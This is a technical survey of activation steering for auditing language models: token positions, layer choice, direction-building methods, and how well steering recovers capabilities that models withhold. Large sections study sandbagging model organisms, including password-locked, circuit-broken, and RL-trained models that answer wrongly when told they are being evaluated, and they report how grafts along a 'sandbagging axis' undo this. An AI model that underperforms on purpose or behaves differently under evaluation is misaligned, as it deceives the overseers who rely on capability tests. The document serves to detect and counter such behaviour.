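**Steering fewer tokens.** In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) steered only the last prompt token, or that token and the next four, then let the model continue without intervention. In four models and five tasks, this often preserved more accuracy than steering every token when both methods changed behaviour by a similar amount, although steering every token sometimes reached a stronger maximum effect. Brief steering could still change the format of a final answer after a long stretch of reasoning.

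Steering fewer positions generally requires more strength. Zhu and Zhu estimate the strength needed at one position by multiplying the original strength by the total attention on all the steered positions and dividing by the attention on that one. If four positions receive equal attention, steering only one of them requires four times the strength. Their comparison tested only four additive strengths, each ten times the last, so the best strength for continuous steering could easily lie between two of them.

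Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip Per Token*, steered only a random share of tokens. Steering half of them kept more than 95% of the toxicity reduction in Llama 3.1 8B. In Gemma 2 2B, perplexity and repetition rose with the share of tokens steered. But they held α fixed as the share changed, so this does not show that random steering beats weaker steering at every token. They also found that the best α rose as the share fell, which suggests that a higher α can partly make up for steering fewer tokens.

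The results depend heavily on which tokens are left unsteered. When Herbster and colleagues stopped steering the prompt and steered only the response, the fixed method's honesty score on Llama fell from 75 to 38 at the same coefficient, while coherence improved by only two points. The malicious instruction probably exerts much of its influence while the model reads the prompt. The same may be true of a locked model that reacts to a missing password.

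**Limiting the shift.** For a single direction, tightening Luo and colleagues' off-target KL range or Raj's capability budget only lowers α, so steering elicits less of the behaviour.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, try to reduce the damage without reducing the push. Their method, COAST, considers all activations $x$ that have the original length and a chosen angle to the steering direction, and picks the one that minimises

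$$(x-h)^{\top}\Sigma\,(x-h)$$

where $h$ is the original activation and $\Sigma$, calculated from ordinary text, gives more weight to directions in which activations are usually large. At the same rate of compliance with harmful requests, COAST kept up to 20 percentage points more benchmark accuracy than plain addition.

Most of that gain seems to come from preserving the activation's length, because COAST hardly improved on a simple rotation to the same angle. Across four models, average compliance differed by −0.7 to 2.1 points and average accuracy by at most about 0.3. Those averages cover every angle from 0° to 180°, so they could hide a larger benefit at moderate strengths. But Aparin and Gaintseva found that addition often did less damage than rotation at large angles, so preserving the length does not reliably prevent damage.

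**Adapting the strength.** Braun and colleagues tested a rule that skips steering on any token whose activation is already further along the direction than the average positive example. In Gemma 4B, the rule reduced the damage but also weakened the effect. For readability, damage fell by 0.07 to 0.10 on the paper's relative scale, while the effect fell by 0.18 to 0.41. These results don't show that the rule gives a better trade-off than a lower fixed coefficient, because the two weren't compared. Zhu and Zhu found that strengths which decayed over time or adapted to the activation did not consistently work better than a short period of steering.

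Heyman and Vandeputte still have the strongest result at matched coherence. Their token-by-token method roughly doubled the trait score achieved by a fixed vector in Llama 3.2 3B. But the method learns its steering strengths by imitating a prompt that produces the behaviour. An evaluator searching for a dormant behaviour may not have such a prompt, and wouldn't need steering to elicit the behaviour if they did.

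## Why does the injection layer matter?

A vector that does nothing at one layer can bring out a behaviour at another. Later layers may cancel a vector added too early, and one added too late may miss the computation that determines the model's answer. Any search for a dormant behaviour therefore has to vary the layer.

### What layer sweeps find

Steering toward a broad behaviour usually works best near the middle of the network. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) swept every layer of two chat models and found that the best layer hardly changed from one behaviour to the next. They chose layer 13 of 32 in Llama 2 7B and layer 21 of 40 in Qwen 1.5 14B.

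Raj's 2026 sweep, which covered Llama 2 7B again along with three newer models, found a similar pattern, with one exception:

| Model | Layers chosen for the seven behaviours | Depth (0 = first layer, 1 = last) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 11–13 of 32 | 0.35–0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12–16 of 32 | 0.39–0.52 |
| Mistral 7B | 13–15 of 32 | 0.42–0.48 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 17–19 of 28 | 0.63–0.70 |

The best layers are close together within each model, but their relative depth differs between Llama and Qwen2.5. An evaluator who used the most common Llama depth, 0.42, would steer Qwen2.5 at layer 11, six layers before the earliest layer Raj chose for that model.

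Early layers may respond so little because a vector built there contains little of the contrast that the evaluator wants to use. *Selective Steering* (2026) compared activations for harmful and harmless requests in Qwen2.5 7B along a single direction. Both kinds of request had coordinates near zero in the early layers. They separated clearly in the middle layers, with opposite signs, and the gap shrank again in the late layers.

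### Separating the layer from the dose

A sweep that uses the same coefficient (α) at every layer confounds the effect of the layer with the effect of steering strength, because the same α gives a different relative strength (η) at each layer. Suppose η is 0.20 at layer 10 and 0.05 at layer 25. If the behaviour appears only at layer 10, the reason could be the layer or the fourfold difference in relative strength.

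Raj's first scan, at α = ±1, has this problem. The closer look at nine layers reduces it, but only for layers that passed the first scan.

Steering at late layers can fail because it is too strong or too weak. In *Look Before You Steer*, the collapse at layer 24 came with a much longer steering vector than the one used at layer 22. At layer 36 of a larger, 9-billion-parameter model, most tested directions needed a larger coefficient than any in the sweep. An evaluator could mistake either result for evidence that late layers have nothing to do with the behaviour.

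The remedy is to test several values of η at every layer. A layer sweep is still necessary because depth matters even when η is equal, as Raj's comparison at η = 0.20 showed.

### The write-and-commit model

Tan, Le and Williams-King offer the most detailed account of why the layer matters, in a causal model of sandbagging. They record the residual stream at the last prompt token on 40 questions, once when the model answers honestly and once when it is locked. At each layer $\ell$, they subtract the average locked state from the average honest state and scale the result to length 1. This gives the sandbagging axis $v_\ell$, which splits the stream into two parts:

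$$s_\ell = v_\ell \cdot h_\ell, \qquad h_\ell^{\perp} = h_\ell - s_\ell\, v_\ell$$

The coordinate $s_\ell$ is a single number that tracks the intent to sandbag. The remainder, $h_\ell^{\perp}$, holds everything else, including the question and eventually the answer.

In the causal model, early layers detect the condition for sandbagging, such as a missing password, and encode the intent to sandbag by changing the coordinate on the axis. A later layer uses the coordinate and the question to determine an answer, then stores it in the remainder. After that, the coordinate no longer affects the answer.

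The intervention is a reference graft, which sets the coordinate at one layer to its average honest value. According to the model, a single graft restores the capability only if

$$\ell_{\text{last write}} \;\le\; \ell \;\le\; \ell_{\text{first commit}}$$

where $\ell_{\text{first commit}}$ is the layer whose output the first commit reads. Both ends of this window count, because the graft acts after a layer has made its own addition and before the next layer reads the stream.

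In an invented example, the honest coordinate is 0, and layers 8, 10 and 12 each lower it by 10 when the model is locked. Layer 19 then uses the coordinate to determine the answer.

| Graft after layer | Coordinate that layer 19 reads | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| No graft | −30 | Wrong |
| 9 | −20 | Wrong |
| 15 | 0 | Right |
| 22 | −30 | Wrong |

The graft after layer 9 removes the first write, but layers 10 and 12 then lower the coordinate again. The graft after layer 22 comes too late, because the wrong answer is already elsewhere in the residual stream. The graft after layer 15 comes after all the writes and before the commit, and a graft after any single layer from 12 to 18 would also work.

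There may be no single layer where an edit is enough. If some layers start to determine the answer before others have finished writing the intent, an edit at one layer can't correct every step that determines the answer, and the evaluator may have to edit several layers. If one layer does both in the same step, no edit can come between the two. Circuit breaking trains a whole band of layers to behave this way.

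The same reasoning probably applies to a CAA vector, although Tan, Le and Williams-King tested only grafts. The early edge of the window should be less strict, because a large enough early push can outlast later writes. In the example, adding 40 after layer 9 would leave the coordinate at +10 when layer 19 reads it. The late edge should be the same, since even a large push along the axis cannot change an answer that the model no longer reads from it.

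### Testing the model on 48 locks

Tan, Le and Williams-King tested the rule on 48 model organisms built from Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Three were prompted to answer wrongly, 15 were password-locked, 15 were circuit-broken, and 15 were trained with reinforcement learning to answer wrongly whenever the prompt said they were being evaluated. The researchers chose a layer for each organism using 20 school science questions, measured recovery (R) on separate ones, and counted an R of at least 0.7 as a success.

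A graft at one layer succeeded in 28 of the 33 runs outside the circuit-broken group, and the median recovery was 0.96. It failed in all 15 circuit-broken models, where the median was 0.02. Four runs illustrate the different outcomes:

| Run | Strongest write | Estimated first commit | R from one layer | R from all layers in the band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, password lock | Layer 15 | Layer 22 | 1.01 | 0.93 |
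| Qwen, reinforcement-learning lock | Layer 24 | Layer 24 | 0.44 | 0.95 |
| Mistral, password lock | Layer 12 | Layer 16 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| Qwen, circuit-broken | Layer 26 | Layer 19 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

(The band covers the upper two-thirds of the network. R can exceed 1 if the grafted model scores slightly higher than the honest one.)

In the Llama run, the writes and the commit are far apart, and a graft at any one layer from 11 to 19 restores the capability. In the Qwen run with the reinforcement-learning lock, writing continues through layer 26, after the first commit, so there is no layer between the last write and the first commit. Grafting five layers raises recovery to 0.76, and grafting the whole band raises it to 0.95.

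The Mistral run fails even though nobody trained it to resist grafts. Its writes and commits seem to be spread over about fifteen layers, each doing a little of both. The circuit-broken run has the same problem by design.

The researchers estimate the first commit by comparing the remainders $h_\ell^{\perp}$ for different questions. They divide the average distance between remainders for questions that get the same answer letter by the average distance for questions that get different letters. A ratio near 1 means that the remainders do not yet reflect the answer. The layer with the largest single drop in this ratio is the estimated first commit.

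The layer with the strongest write predicts fairly well where a graft works. Across the 33 runs, it correlated with the layer of best recovery at r = 0.84, and the two were within two layers of each other in 23 runs. In the median run, the best recovery came one layer deeper than the strongest write. However, much of the correlation comes from four runs where the strongest write was unusually late, at layer 24 or beyond. Without them, r falls to about 0.58.

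The late edge of the window is harder to predict. In ten runs, the last layer that worked was the one just before the estimated commit, as the rule predicts. But in 13 of the 28 successful runs, at least one layer after the estimated commit also worked. In three Mistral runs, only layers between 27 and 30 worked, although the estimated commit was at layer 16 or 19. The estimates may be poor, or some language models may commit in several steps and can still be corrected after the first. So although the model explains well why a single edit can be enough, an evaluator still has to sweep the layers to find the right one.

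The right layer also depends slightly on the questions. When the researchers reused the same layers and axes on OpenBookQA, another set of science questions, 25 of the 33 runs succeeded and the median recovery fell to 0.82. In each of the three new failures, a different layer would have recovered at least 0.84, so testing a few neighbouring layers on the new questions could have prevented them.

### Why editing more layers can do worse

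The right layer is hard to predict, and editing all of them is not always safer. In 11 of the 33 runs, grafting the whole band recovered over 0.05 less than grafting the one selected layer. In two of Qwen's password locks, recovery fell from about 1.0 with the single layer to 0.44 and 0.57 with the whole band.

One likely reason is that a graft gives every question the same coordinate on the axis, so it also removes any useful information the axis held about the particular question. That loss may be harmless at one layer but add up over twenty layers. Grafts after the last commit no longer affect whether the model sandbags, so they can only do harm. These explanations fit the results, but the experiments did not test them directly.

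Adding vectors at several layers has a simpler problem, which is that the dose accumulates. Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026), in *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, found that CAA vectors from the most effective layers of Llama 3 8B point in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.65. Three such vectors of equal length add up to one about 2.6 times as long:

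$$\sqrt{3 + 6 \times 0.65} \approx 2.6$$

Steering at three layers is therefore partly a way of steering harder. The damage can grow quickly as more layers are steered. Nelwan and Wicaksono counted cases in which steering raised the perplexity of the model's written explanation by more than 100. For one trait in Llama 3 8B, they found 30 such cases with three steered layers, 261 with four and 624 with five.

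A fairer test keeps the total strength fixed and changes only how it is divided among the layers. Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025), in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, did this for a Gaussian schedule, in which the strength peaks at a central layer μ and falls off on both sides:

$$\alpha_\ell = \exp\left(-\frac{(\ell-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

A Gaussian schedule spreads the steering over more layers as its width, σ, increases. The comparison with other schedules used MASK, a benchmark that first asks for a model's belief in a neutral setting and then pressures the model to contradict it. A model is honest if its statement under pressure matches its own belief, whether or not that belief is true. Llama 3.1 8B had an honesty score of 20.8 without steering. With the total strength held equal, the Gaussian schedule raised the score to 38.0, a random division among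 the layers raised it to 27.6, and an equal division raised it to 24.3. Steering a block of neighbouring layers around the best one lowered it to 11.9. The order was similar in Qwen2.5 7B, but the differences were smaller.

The Gaussian schedule also beat single-layer steering in six of seven models:

| Model | Unsteered | Best single layer | Gaussian schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 14.0 | 29.3 | 31.1 |
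| Llama 3.2 3B | 21.1 | 31.4 | 34.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.8 | 33.3 | 38.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 18.9 | 40.7 | 32.9 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 28.2 | 28.2 | 34.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 27.0 | 24.4 | 33.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 23.4 | 20.9 | 30.1 |

This comparison is weaker evidence for spreading the steering out, because the doses may differ. The best single-layer strength found for Llama 3.1 8B was 2, the highest tested, whereas a Gaussian schedule with σ = 5 has a total strength of about 12.5 across all layers. The final scores also include the quarter of the benchmark that Góral and colleagues used to choose the settings, and they did not report whether the text stayed coherent. Still, the two Qwen models that became less honest under single-layer steering show that an evaluator who tested only one layer could have concluded that the vector had the wrong sign.

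### Predicting the layer without a full sweep

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, uses a tool called the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the residual stream at an earlier layer:

$$\text{logits}_\ell = W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_\ell)$$

Here LN is the final normalisation and $W_U$ is the matrix that turns activations into a score for each token. Billa's measure is the share of prompts for which the correct next word already has the highest score at a given layer. The prompts test simple facts and patterns, such as sums, capitals and days of the week. Across layers, the measure correlated at 0.63 to 0.92 with how much steering raised the probability of a chosen word.

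For these tasks, the best layers were near the end of the network. In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, the measure was zero up to layer 15 and rose sharply between layers 18 and 24. Adding a "Paris" vector at the middle layer left the completions unchanged, but the same method at layer 22 made the model place Big Ben in "the heart of Paris, France".

Steering at the layer with the highest measure gave at least 99.6% of the best possible effect in four of five task families. For geography, the measure was highest at the final layer, where steering had almost no effect, but excluding that layer fixed the error. Always steering at the second-to-last layer is a much simpler rule and did nearly as well, with between 79% and 100% of the best effect, so the measure adds only a little for this kind of task.

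Billa's more important result may be that steering can fail at a layer where the information is present. A trained classifier could separate the two groups of prompts with more than 93% accuracy at every layer. But for sequences such as days of the week, steering at the classifier's best layer raised the target word's probability by 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best layer for steering. Each activation has 2,304 numbers, so a classifier can separate almost any two small groups, even using a difference that later layers ignore.

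This measure is poorly suited to finding withheld capabilities. On prompts that the unsteered model got wrong, the correct word scored highest at most 17% of the time at any layer. A locked model gets nearly everything wrong, so steering would probably appear unable to help by this measure, even where a graft in a middle layer would restore the answers. Billa explains that steering works in late layers because the vector, passed through the output step, points at the target word. Raising the probability of "Paris" this directly reveals little about what the model would otherwise have said.

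Other methods rank layers using only the examples that produced the steering vector. LayerNavigator scores layers higher when positive and negative examples are well separated and the differences between paired examples point the same way. *TopoSteer* (Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues, 2026) instead scores layers higher when those differences vary widely. It treats each difference as a point, connects the points with the shortest possible network of lines, and scores the layer by the network's total length.

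LayerNavigator and TopoSteer both rank layers for steering, and both were tested on yes-or-no questions about six personality traits. In Llama 3 8B, the average probability of the answer that fits the trait was 77.6% without steering, 80.0% with a randomly chosen layer, 81.3% with LayerNavigator and 83.4% with TopoSteer. In Qwen2.5 7B, all four figures were between 85.2% and 85.9%, so the choice of layer hardly mattered. The standard version of TopoSteer beat LayerNavigator in 7 of 15 comparisons, and taking the better of TopoSteer's two versions each time raises that to 10. These rankings take little enough compute to help order the layers for a sweep, but the evidence is too mixed for an evaluator to rely on them to rule any layer out.

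### Different layers for different inputs

A layer that works best on average may be a poor choice for a particular prompt. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) measured this with CAA on 13 behaviours in *Where to Steer*. For each prompt, they calculated how quickly the model's preference for the target answer rose with the steering coefficient. The best layer for a prompt was on average 3.8 layers from the best fixed layer in Llama 2 7B and 6.5 layers from it in Qwen 1.5 14B. This is compatible with the stable layers that Tan, Chanin and colleagues found, because their sweep averaged over the prompts in each dataset.

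Choosing the best layer for every prompt increased the average effect by 55% in Llama and 86% in Qwen. These figures are upper limits because they come from choosing the layer after seeing the results. Gadgil and colleagues then trained a small network to predict the best layer from the text of the prompt, which increased the average effect on new prompts by about 19% in Llama and 12% in Qwen. In Llama, the share of prompts that moved in the intended direction rose from 75% to 85%, so some of the apparent resistance to steering at a fixed layer comes from using a poor layer for that prompt.

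Nelwan and Wicaksono extended the idea to several layers per prompt. They first searched every set of three layers to find the largest gain for each prompt. A predictor given only the prompt achieved 93% of that gain in Llama 3 8B and 65% in Aya Expanse 8B. They also used a rule that stops adding layers once another one no longer helps. It used an average of 2.6 layers in Llama and 1.8 in Aya, and it avoided nearly all the severe damage that came with steering a fixed number of layers.

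Both predictors learn from examples where the researchers know which answer shows the behaviour and how well steering worked at each layer. An evaluator looking for an unknown dormant behaviour has no such examples. They can still try several layers on each prompt and record whether the behaviour appears at any of them. They should then repeat the search with random vectors, because trying several layers also gives a vector with no effect more chances to produce a hit.

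## How does the choice of direction change the result?

Two vectors built for the same behaviour can point in very different directions and still steer about equally well. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, 2025) built CAA vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat, using seven kinds of prompt on the same questions. Some prompts added an instruction or worked examples, and some already contained the answer. Vectors from different kinds of prompt had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, yet no kind clearly steered better than the others. A direction that works may therefore be one of many. If a direction fails, the cause may be how the evaluator built it rather than a limit on what the model can do.

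### What each method needs in advance

Most methods start from examples of the behaviour, which is awkward when the behaviour is dormant.

| Method | Direction | What the evaluator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference (CAA) | Average positive activation minus average negative one | Labelled examples of the behaviour and its opposite |
| Trained probe | Weights of a linear classifier that separates the two groups | The same labelled examples |
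| Principal component of positives | Axis along which the positive examples vary most | Positive examples only |
| Principal component of differences | Main axis of the differences between examples | Examples of both kinds, with some labels to fix the sign |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | One of many directions learned from unlabelled text | A way to recognise the right feature |
| Unsupervised search | A vector that strongly changes later activations | Some prompts, and time to read what each vector does |

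A probe and a mean difference can disagree even with perfect data. Suppose a behaviour raises the first of two numbers by 2 and leaves the second alone, but the two numbers also rise and fall together for unrelated reasons. With variances of 2 and 1 and a covariance of 1, linear discriminant analysis, a standard formula for the best separating direction, gives

$$\Sigma^{-1}(\mu^{+}-\mu^{-}) = \begin{pmatrix}1 & -1\\ -1 & 2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2\\0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2\\-2\end{pmatrix}$$

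The classifier subtracts the second number to cancel the shared noise, which makes it a better detector. But steering along its direction, (2, −2), also lowers the second number, which the behaviour never changes. Steering along the mean difference, (2, 0), changes only the first number.

Principal components have a different weakness, because nothing in the method ties the main axis of variation among examples of threats to threatening itself. That axis might instead be the examples' topic, or who is being threatened.

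A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few directions, called features, chosen from a very long list. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) points out that an SAE can be trained without choosing a target behaviour first, whereas evaluators usually build steering vectors for behaviours they have already picked. The evaluator still has to find a relevant feature, and the list may not contain one.

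Unsupervised search looks for the behaviours themselves. *Steering Beyond the Support* (2026) describes how Mack and Turner modelled the effect of a push at an early layer on later layers, then used the resulting vectors to elicit hidden capabilities, changes of tone and jailbreaks. This method seems best suited to finding behaviours that nobody has seen. But the evaluator has to read the output of every candidate vector, and testing more candidates produces more false alarms, as does testing more layers and coefficients.

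Examples can also come from other models. *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (2026) extracts a direction from several source models, converts it to a shared coordinate system and reconstructs it in a new model. The new model only has to process a neutral set of anchor texts and never has to show the behaviour, so if the behaviour then appears, the borrowed direction may well have supplied it.

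### AxBench and later comparisons

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, January 2025), the usual historical reference for comparing these methods, steered Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters toward hundreds of concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Each concept had 144 training examples, half of them positive. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 2 on expressing the concept, on following the instruction and on fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them made it zero.

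Prompting did best, followed by fine-tuning. SAE features did worse than mean differences at both steering and detecting whether a text contained a concept. The only steering vectors that were competitive with prompting and fine-tuning came from a new method that trains one direction to both detect and steer.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, partly overturned the verdict on SAEs. They suspected that the features had poor labels, so they matched features to the tags users had put on Stack Exchange posts, and chose a strength for each feature. With these features, steering Gemma 2 9B came close to the fine-tuning score in *AxBench* but remained below prompting. However, the procedure keeps only the 50 best matches in each forum, so it shows that some features steer well, but not that an evaluator can find one for a particular behaviour. Prompting also scored higher on the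 new labels than on the old ones, so the new concepts were probably easier.

The older ranking still holds in the only available comparison for withheld capabilities. When Le and colleagues steered two sandbagging models, SAE directions recovered less of the withheld capability than mean differences did.

*AxBench* mostly tests whether a vector can insert a topic that comes from the vector itself. A method that does well on it is good at controlling the model's output but may not be good at finding something the model already had.

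### When the vector contains the wrong thing

A mean difference contains everything that differs on average between the two sets of examples. With CAA, one such difference is the answer letter. Let $d$ be the part of the difference that reflects the behaviour, and $a$ and $b$ the contributions of the letters A and B. If the behaviour is answer A in a share $p$ of the questions, the vector is

$$v = d + p\,(a-b) + (1-p)\,(b-a) = d + (2p-1)(a-b)$$

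The answer letters cancel out of the steering vector when $p$, the fraction of contrast pairs in which A is the answer showing the behaviour, is 0.5. At $p$ = 0.7, the vector contains 0.4 times the difference between the letters, and steering makes the model favour A whatever the question. If the test questions have the same imbalance, this preference for A raises the behaviour score even if the behaviour itself hasn't changed. Tan, Chanin and colleagues found that spurious biases of this general kind contributed substantially to the apparent effect of steering for some concepts.

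Length and tone are harder to balance. If every example of manipulation is longer and warmer than its harmless counterpart, adding more such pairs will not remove these unwanted differences. The evaluator has to rewrite the examples so that only the behaviour differs.

The point at which the evaluator records the activations matters too. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, kept the rest of the procedure fixed and varied only the text and the recorded position. For replies full of emojis, the "prompt only" text asks for emojis and poses a question, while the "answer only" text is an emoji-filled reply. The table gives the share of replies that showed the target and stayed readable, averaged over three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters:

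| Text that the model reads | Last token | Average over tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| Prompt and answer | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| Answer only | 0.22 | 0.20 |

Each score comes from the best layer and strength in a sweep, so the absolute figures are biased upward. Prompt-only, last-token vectors also outperformed averages of answers when Ye and colleagues chose the settings on separate questions.

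They argue that an activation recorded just before a behaviour prepares the model to produce it, whereas one recorded afterwards mostly reflects that it has already happened. They tested this with tasks such as giving the opposite of "big". Vectors recorded before the answer steered far better than vectors from text that already contained "small". Removing the component along the "before" direction also made answer-based vectors much less effective. In Qwen2.5 7B, it lowered the success of prompt-and-answer vectors from 0.53 to 0.33.

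Even the better recordings contain unrelated material, such as the question and the opening words of the reply. Ye and colleagues remove it by running the same ending without the instruction and examples, then subtracting the resulting activation. For mean vectors, using this subtraction instead of ordinary negative examples raised success from 0.60 to 0.86 in Gemma, from 0.35 to 0.55 in Llama and from 0.58 to 0.73 in Qwen.

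With the cleaner data, the choice between mean differences and principal components also mattered less. *Annotating the Chain-of-Thought* (2025) cites evidence that mean differences often perform better. With ordinary negatives, Ye and colleagues found that principal components did better, by 7 to 17 percentage points. After the subtraction, the two methods were within 5 points of each other in every model. Improving the examples therefore seems to matter more than choosing between the two methods.

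This result does not fit well with Braun and colleagues' finding that the kind of prompt made little difference, because their seven kinds also included activations recorded before and after the answer. But they used forced-choice questions, one layer and a coefficient of 1, so the source of the activations may matter more for free text.

Prompts that ask for the behaviour are the strongest source of steering vectors, but they also put the request into the recorded activations, so the vector may work much like a hidden instruction. In an audit, steering with such a vector is a good way to test whether a model can do something, but weak evidence that it tends to do it.

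### Weak and erratic vectors

Braun and colleagues found two warning signs that an evaluator can check before steering. The first is low directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between each pair's own difference and the final vector. The second is poor separation of the positive and negative examples along the vector, which they measured as

$$d' = \frac{|\text{mean}^{+} - \text{mean}^{-}|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{var}^{+} + \text{var}^{-}\right)}}$$

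where the means and variances are those of the coordinates in each group. Behaviours with high agreement and a high $d'$ had larger steering effects and fewer questions on which steering backfired. Overall, steering made the target answer less likely on about a third of questions, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% between behaviours. The evidence comes from a single older model and forced-choice questions, but both checks are cheap.

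Neither check shows directly whether there were enough examples. For that, the evaluator can split the pairs at random into two halves, build a vector from each and compare them. If the noise is independent between pairs, the cosine similarity of the two vectors is roughly

$$c \approx \frac{1}{1 + \rho/n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of pairs in each half, and $\rho$ is the squared length of the noise in one pair's difference divided by the squared length of the true average difference. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) similarly proves that the variance of a mean-difference vector falls as 1/N with the number of comparison examples. A vector built from all the pairs has a cosine similarity of about $\sqrt{2c/(1+c)}$ with the direction that unlimited data would give, where $c$ is the split-half agreement. An agreement of 0.6 implies a similarity of 0.87, which is usable,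 while an agreement of 0.02 implies only 0.20.

In the second case, a push with a relative strength of 0.20 moves the activation by only 0.04 in the intended direction, and the rest of the push goes in other directions. The behaviour score may then stay flat at every strength that leaves the text readable, as it would if the model lacked the behaviour.

The number of pairs needed varies widely. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), a thesis that extends the 2025 experiments, for most of the 36 behaviours, vectors from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with a vector from 500 pairs. Behaviours that were hard to steer needed more pairs. But the 150 pairs were drawn from the same 500, which inflates the similarity. By the formula above, a similarity of 0.95 in that test corresponds to about 0.86 between vectors from two separate sets of 150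 pairs.

bamdad's flat formality curve for Mistral 7B shows what this check can catch. The formality vector changed direction each time bamdad rebuilt it, while those for sentiment and verbosity stayed stable. The formality vector also did little damage. At a strength that reduced Qwen's scores on MMLU and GSM8K to zero, Mistral's MMLU score fell only from 0.58 to 0.53.

bamdad calls the vector noise, but that is probably not the whole story. Two unrelated vectors of 4,096 numbers almost always have a cosine similarity within a few hundredths of zero, so the values of −0.81 and 0.69 between rebuilt formality vectors suggest that they shared much of one axis and differed in sign. The tool uses principal components, whose sign is arbitrary until labelled examples fix it. If formal and informal examples hardly differ along the main axis, the sign can flip from one subsample to the next. A mean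 difference might have steered Mistral where this vector did not.

High split-half agreement does not rule out contamination, because both halves of the data can share the same flaw. The halves should therefore differ in whatever might have leaked into the vector. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) used different speakers in each half to test emotion vectors in a speech model, and found that shared speaker identity accounted for about a third of the apparent similarity between emotions. The anger vectors from the two halves agreed at 0.65, but anger also agreed with surprise at 0.60. For sadness, the margin over the closest other emotion was 0.58. The size of this margin separated the emotions that steering could elicit from those it could not, so evaluators should report similarity to the closest other vector as well as split-half agreement.

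### Withholding directions across tasks and mechanisms

Locked models need far fewer examples. Le and colleagues built directions from activations of a password-locked Qwen2.5 1.5B, recorded with and without the password, and used them for reference grafts:

| Pairs | Cosine similarity with the full-data direction | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 91% |
| 2 | 0.90 | 97% |
| 5 | 0.97 | 100% |
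| 50 | 1.00 | 99% |

Two to five pairs were enough, and five were still enough when the researchers also used them to choose the layers. The lock presumably makes this easy, since training installed one switch that changes the activations in nearly the same way for every question. In the formula above, $\rho$ is about 0.4 here, compared with about 24 for a behaviour that just reaches 0.95 in the thesis's test.

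A direction built from one subject also works on others. Le and colleagues trained locks covering two sets of questions at once, built the direction from one set and tested it on the other. The sets included ARC-Easy (school science) and the biology and cybersecurity parts of WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge. Steering with a direction built from ARC-Easy recovered withheld WMDP answers about as well as using one built from WMDP itself. Averaged over all combinations, recovery across subjects was 91% to 98% in four model sizes, compared with about 6% for a random direction. Within one lock, the direction seems to encode that the model is withholding an answer, regardless of subject. Transfer between separately trained locks was weaker, at 48% to 76%.

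A steering direction found for one way of installing sandbagging does not carry over well to others. Le and colleagues compared models told to answer wrongly by a prompt, models fine-tuned with a password lock, and models that learned to sandbag through reinforcement learning. The absolute cosine similarity with the fine-tuned direction was 0.06 to 0.13 for the prompted direction and 0.17 to 0.26 for the reinforcement-learned one, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. In four models, steering with the prompted direction recovered about 0% of what the fine-tuned lock withheld. Steering prompted models with the fine-tuned direction gave partial and noisy recovery.

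Geometry explains much of the failure. A push of length $L$ along one direction moves the coordinate along another by only $L$ times their cosine similarity. For the fine-tuned lock in Qwen2.5 1.5B, the locked and honest coordinates are 96 units apart. If the cosine similarity were 0.1, covering that distance would take a push of 960 units, and the steering would probably ruin the text before reaching that strength.

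If an auditor does not know how a behaviour was installed, a null result from the easiest direction to build therefore rules out very little. That direction comes from telling the model to answer wrongly and comparing the result with its normal answers, and it failed on fine-tuned locks. The same problem affects detection. A direction from one subject identified sandbagging on another almost perfectly, but it scored 0.42 across mechanisms, where 0.5 is chance.

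One option is to train several model organisms from the same base model, each with a different kind of lock, and test a direction from each on the suspect model. However, directions transfer imperfectly between separately trained locks, and none of the organisms may have the suspect model's kind of lock. A few honest examples from the suspect model itself would be better. They can come from a harmless subject, such as school science, if the model also sandbags on that subject. A model that withholds only hazardous knowledge has no locked state on school science to compare with the honest one.

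Le and colleagues also built a direction without using the password. They derived it from the activation changes that would make correct school-science answers more likely, and steering with it recovered only about 28% of the withheld WMDP performance.

### Curved paths

All these methods assume that one straight direction suits every activation. Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) challenge this in *Curveball Steering*. They trained small networks to model the surface on which activations lie, then divided the distance between two points along that surface by the straight-line distance. A ratio of 1 would mean the space is flat. Many of the ratios were larger, and the pattern differed between behaviours such as power-seeking and corrigibility. The measure also lengthens paths through regions where the networks disagree, so some of the apparent curvature may come from sparse data.

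Their steering method uses kernel principal component analysis, which compares activations with a polynomial such as

$$k(x, y) = (x \cdot y + \gamma)^{p}, \qquad p = 2 \text{ or } 3$$

The method maps each activation into a space where some curved patterns become straight. It moves the activation along a straight line there, maps it back approximately, and restores whatever the mapping left out. In the original space, the path is curved, and its direction and length depend on the starting point.

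The results are mixed. On forced-choice questions, curved steering had the larger effect in seven of eight comparisons:

| Model and path | Corrigibility | Power-seeking | Self-awareness | Wealth-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
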